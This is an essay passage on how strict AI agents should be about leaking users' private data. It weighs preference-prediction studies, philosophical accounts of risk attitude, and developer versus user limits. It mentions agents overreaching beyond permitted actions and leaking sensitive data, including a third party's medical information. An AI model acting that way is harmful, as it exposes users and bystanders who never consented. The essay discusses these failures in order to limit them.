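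Even a firm rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan also built a system that used an AI model to sort agents' tools into categories. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the blocked category. These misses aren't independent, because a miscategorised tool can get through every time the agent uses it. If each attempted leak instead had an independent 14% chance of getting past the rule, Maya could tolerate about seven times as many attempts as before.

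### Predicting what a user would allow

An agent could ask users less often if it could predict their answers. Wu and colleagues built a system that learned from each person's earlier choices and those of similar people. It correctly predicted 85.1% of decisions about sharing data. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it decided only the 25.9% of cases in which it was most confident.

These figures are less impressive than they look. People had agreed to share in 69% of the decisions in the test, so a system that always predicted "share" would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier choices, the system was right only 66.9% of the time. The test also left out more than half of all decisions, because in those the person had wanted the assistant to ask again next time. In those cases, people may not have had a settled preference to predict.

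The errors would also be far too frequent for sensitive data. The system wrongly predicted agreement in 15.2% of the cases where people had refused, which amounts to about one unwanted disclosure in every 21 decisions. Maya's break-even limit for her journal is one in 10,000. A safer system could refuse requests automatically but would ask the user before sharing anything sensitive. A wrong refusal usually causes some inconvenience, and Maya can correct it.

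Describing a user to an AI model isn't a good substitute for knowing what that user has decided before. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine models information about 1,000 real people and tested how well the models predicted those people's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model, given people's experience with AI and their general attitudes to privacy, matched 40.4% of the answers. This is better than guessing, because most questions had four or five possible answers. For the same reason, it can't be compared directly with the 85.1% for yes-or-no decisions.

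In many cases, knowing someone's stated attitudes to privacy helped the models less than knowing their experience with AI. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox. So a developer who set Maya's leak limit from a questionnaire about her general privacy concerns could easily get it wrong.

Even a perfect prediction of what a user would choose could be a poor guide to what an agent should do. If a user often shares data because she wrongly believes a task requires it, a system that learns from her choices will repeat her mistake more often than she could herself.

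### Whose limit should count

Designers who could predict Maya's choices perfectly would still have to decide whether to follow them. They could use the limit on failure probability that she states, the limit she would set if she understood the risks, or a limit calculated from expected harm.

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two ways of thinking about an agent. If it is a representative that acts in the user's name, it should take the risks the user would take, as a personal assistant would. If it is a tool for getting good results, its developer can choose how cautious it is, and users can choose among versions, as investors choose between conservative and aggressive funds.

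The case for matching the user's attitude to risk is strongest if people care about the risks themselves as well as the results. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client may still object, because the adviser took a risk the client would have refused. Maya may likewise object to an agent that takes chances with her journal, even if the journal never leaks. It would also be paternalistic to override her limit because a developer calculates that more risk is acceptable.

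Following a user's attitude to risk requires measuring it, however, and her stated limits may contradict each other. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, people's actual behaviour is a better guide to their attitude to risk than their hypothetical choices. But past behaviour is little help if the only behaviour on record is clicking "approve".

Even someone who understands the odds perfectly can have conflicting attitudes to risk. Johanna Thoma notes in the abstract of the Global Priorities Institute paper *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that people tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently. This is irrational under the standard theory of rational choice, but the theory doesn't determine which attitude they should change. Suppose each message an agent handles brings Maya $1.50 of help and a 1% chance of a $100 error. If she is cautious, she might refuse that gamble for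 a single message. Over a year of 7,300 messages, though, she would gain $3,650 on average, with almost no chance of losing money overall. An agent that copied her caution message by message would refuse every time, even though she would gladly accept the year's gambles as a whole.

Developers also see risks differently from users because they decide for many people at once. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma argues that which choice seems best can depend on whether choices are considered individually or in aggregate. Suppose a cautious agent is worth $300 a year to each user and never leaks. A bolder one is worth $600 but has a 1% yearly chance of a $20,000 leak, so it is worth $400 on average. Across a million users, the bolder agent yields about $100 million more in net value each year but causes about 10,000 leaks. A developer who adds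 up everyone's gains and losses would choose the bolder agent. Each user might reasonably prefer the cautious one, because other users' gains would not offset her loss.

The philosopher Lara Buchak would have developers who don't know what users want assume the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. A driver, for example, can fix broken seat belts without asking the passengers, even if that makes them late, but should ask before driving with the belts broken. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule treats exposure to a loss as worse than missing out on a gain, and so already assumes that people should avoid risk. Their objection has less force for leaks than for investments, because a user can later loosen the settings of an agent she finds too cautious but can't undo a leak of her journal.

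The limit Maya would set with good information seems the best of the three for her own data. It reflects her attitude to risk without holding her to a number she gave before she knew the leak rate, the likely harm and how often she makes the same mistake herself. Calculating expected harm still requires asking her, since only she can say how bad it would be for her if her journal were exposed. But somebody has to decide what information she sees, and a developer who profits from a lenient limit shouldn't do so alone.

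Maya's limit also shouldn't apply to other people's secrets. Her inbox may contain the diagnosis of a friend who never agreed to let an agent read it. For such information, the developer needs to set a minimum standard based on the harm to the friend, which Maya can tighten but not loosen. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which an agent follows its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. For instance, an automated car shouldn't speed through traffic just because its owner likes to drive that way.

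Relying on users' own limits is also risky because a developer can make people more lenient without making the agent safer. All three groups in Yan's experiment reported feeling in control, including the one that blocked the least overreach. If a developer treats users' willingness to delegate as proof that the leak rate is acceptable, a reassuring badge will seem to work as well as reducing leaks, and will cost much less.

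An experimenter could test whether users' trust reflects an agent's actual safety by giving some users an agent with a "privacy protected" badge and others an agent with access to less data, then measuring both trust and leaks. If the badge raised trust as much as the restriction did, trust would be useless as a measure of safety, and developers would have to base their reliability targets on counted leaks.
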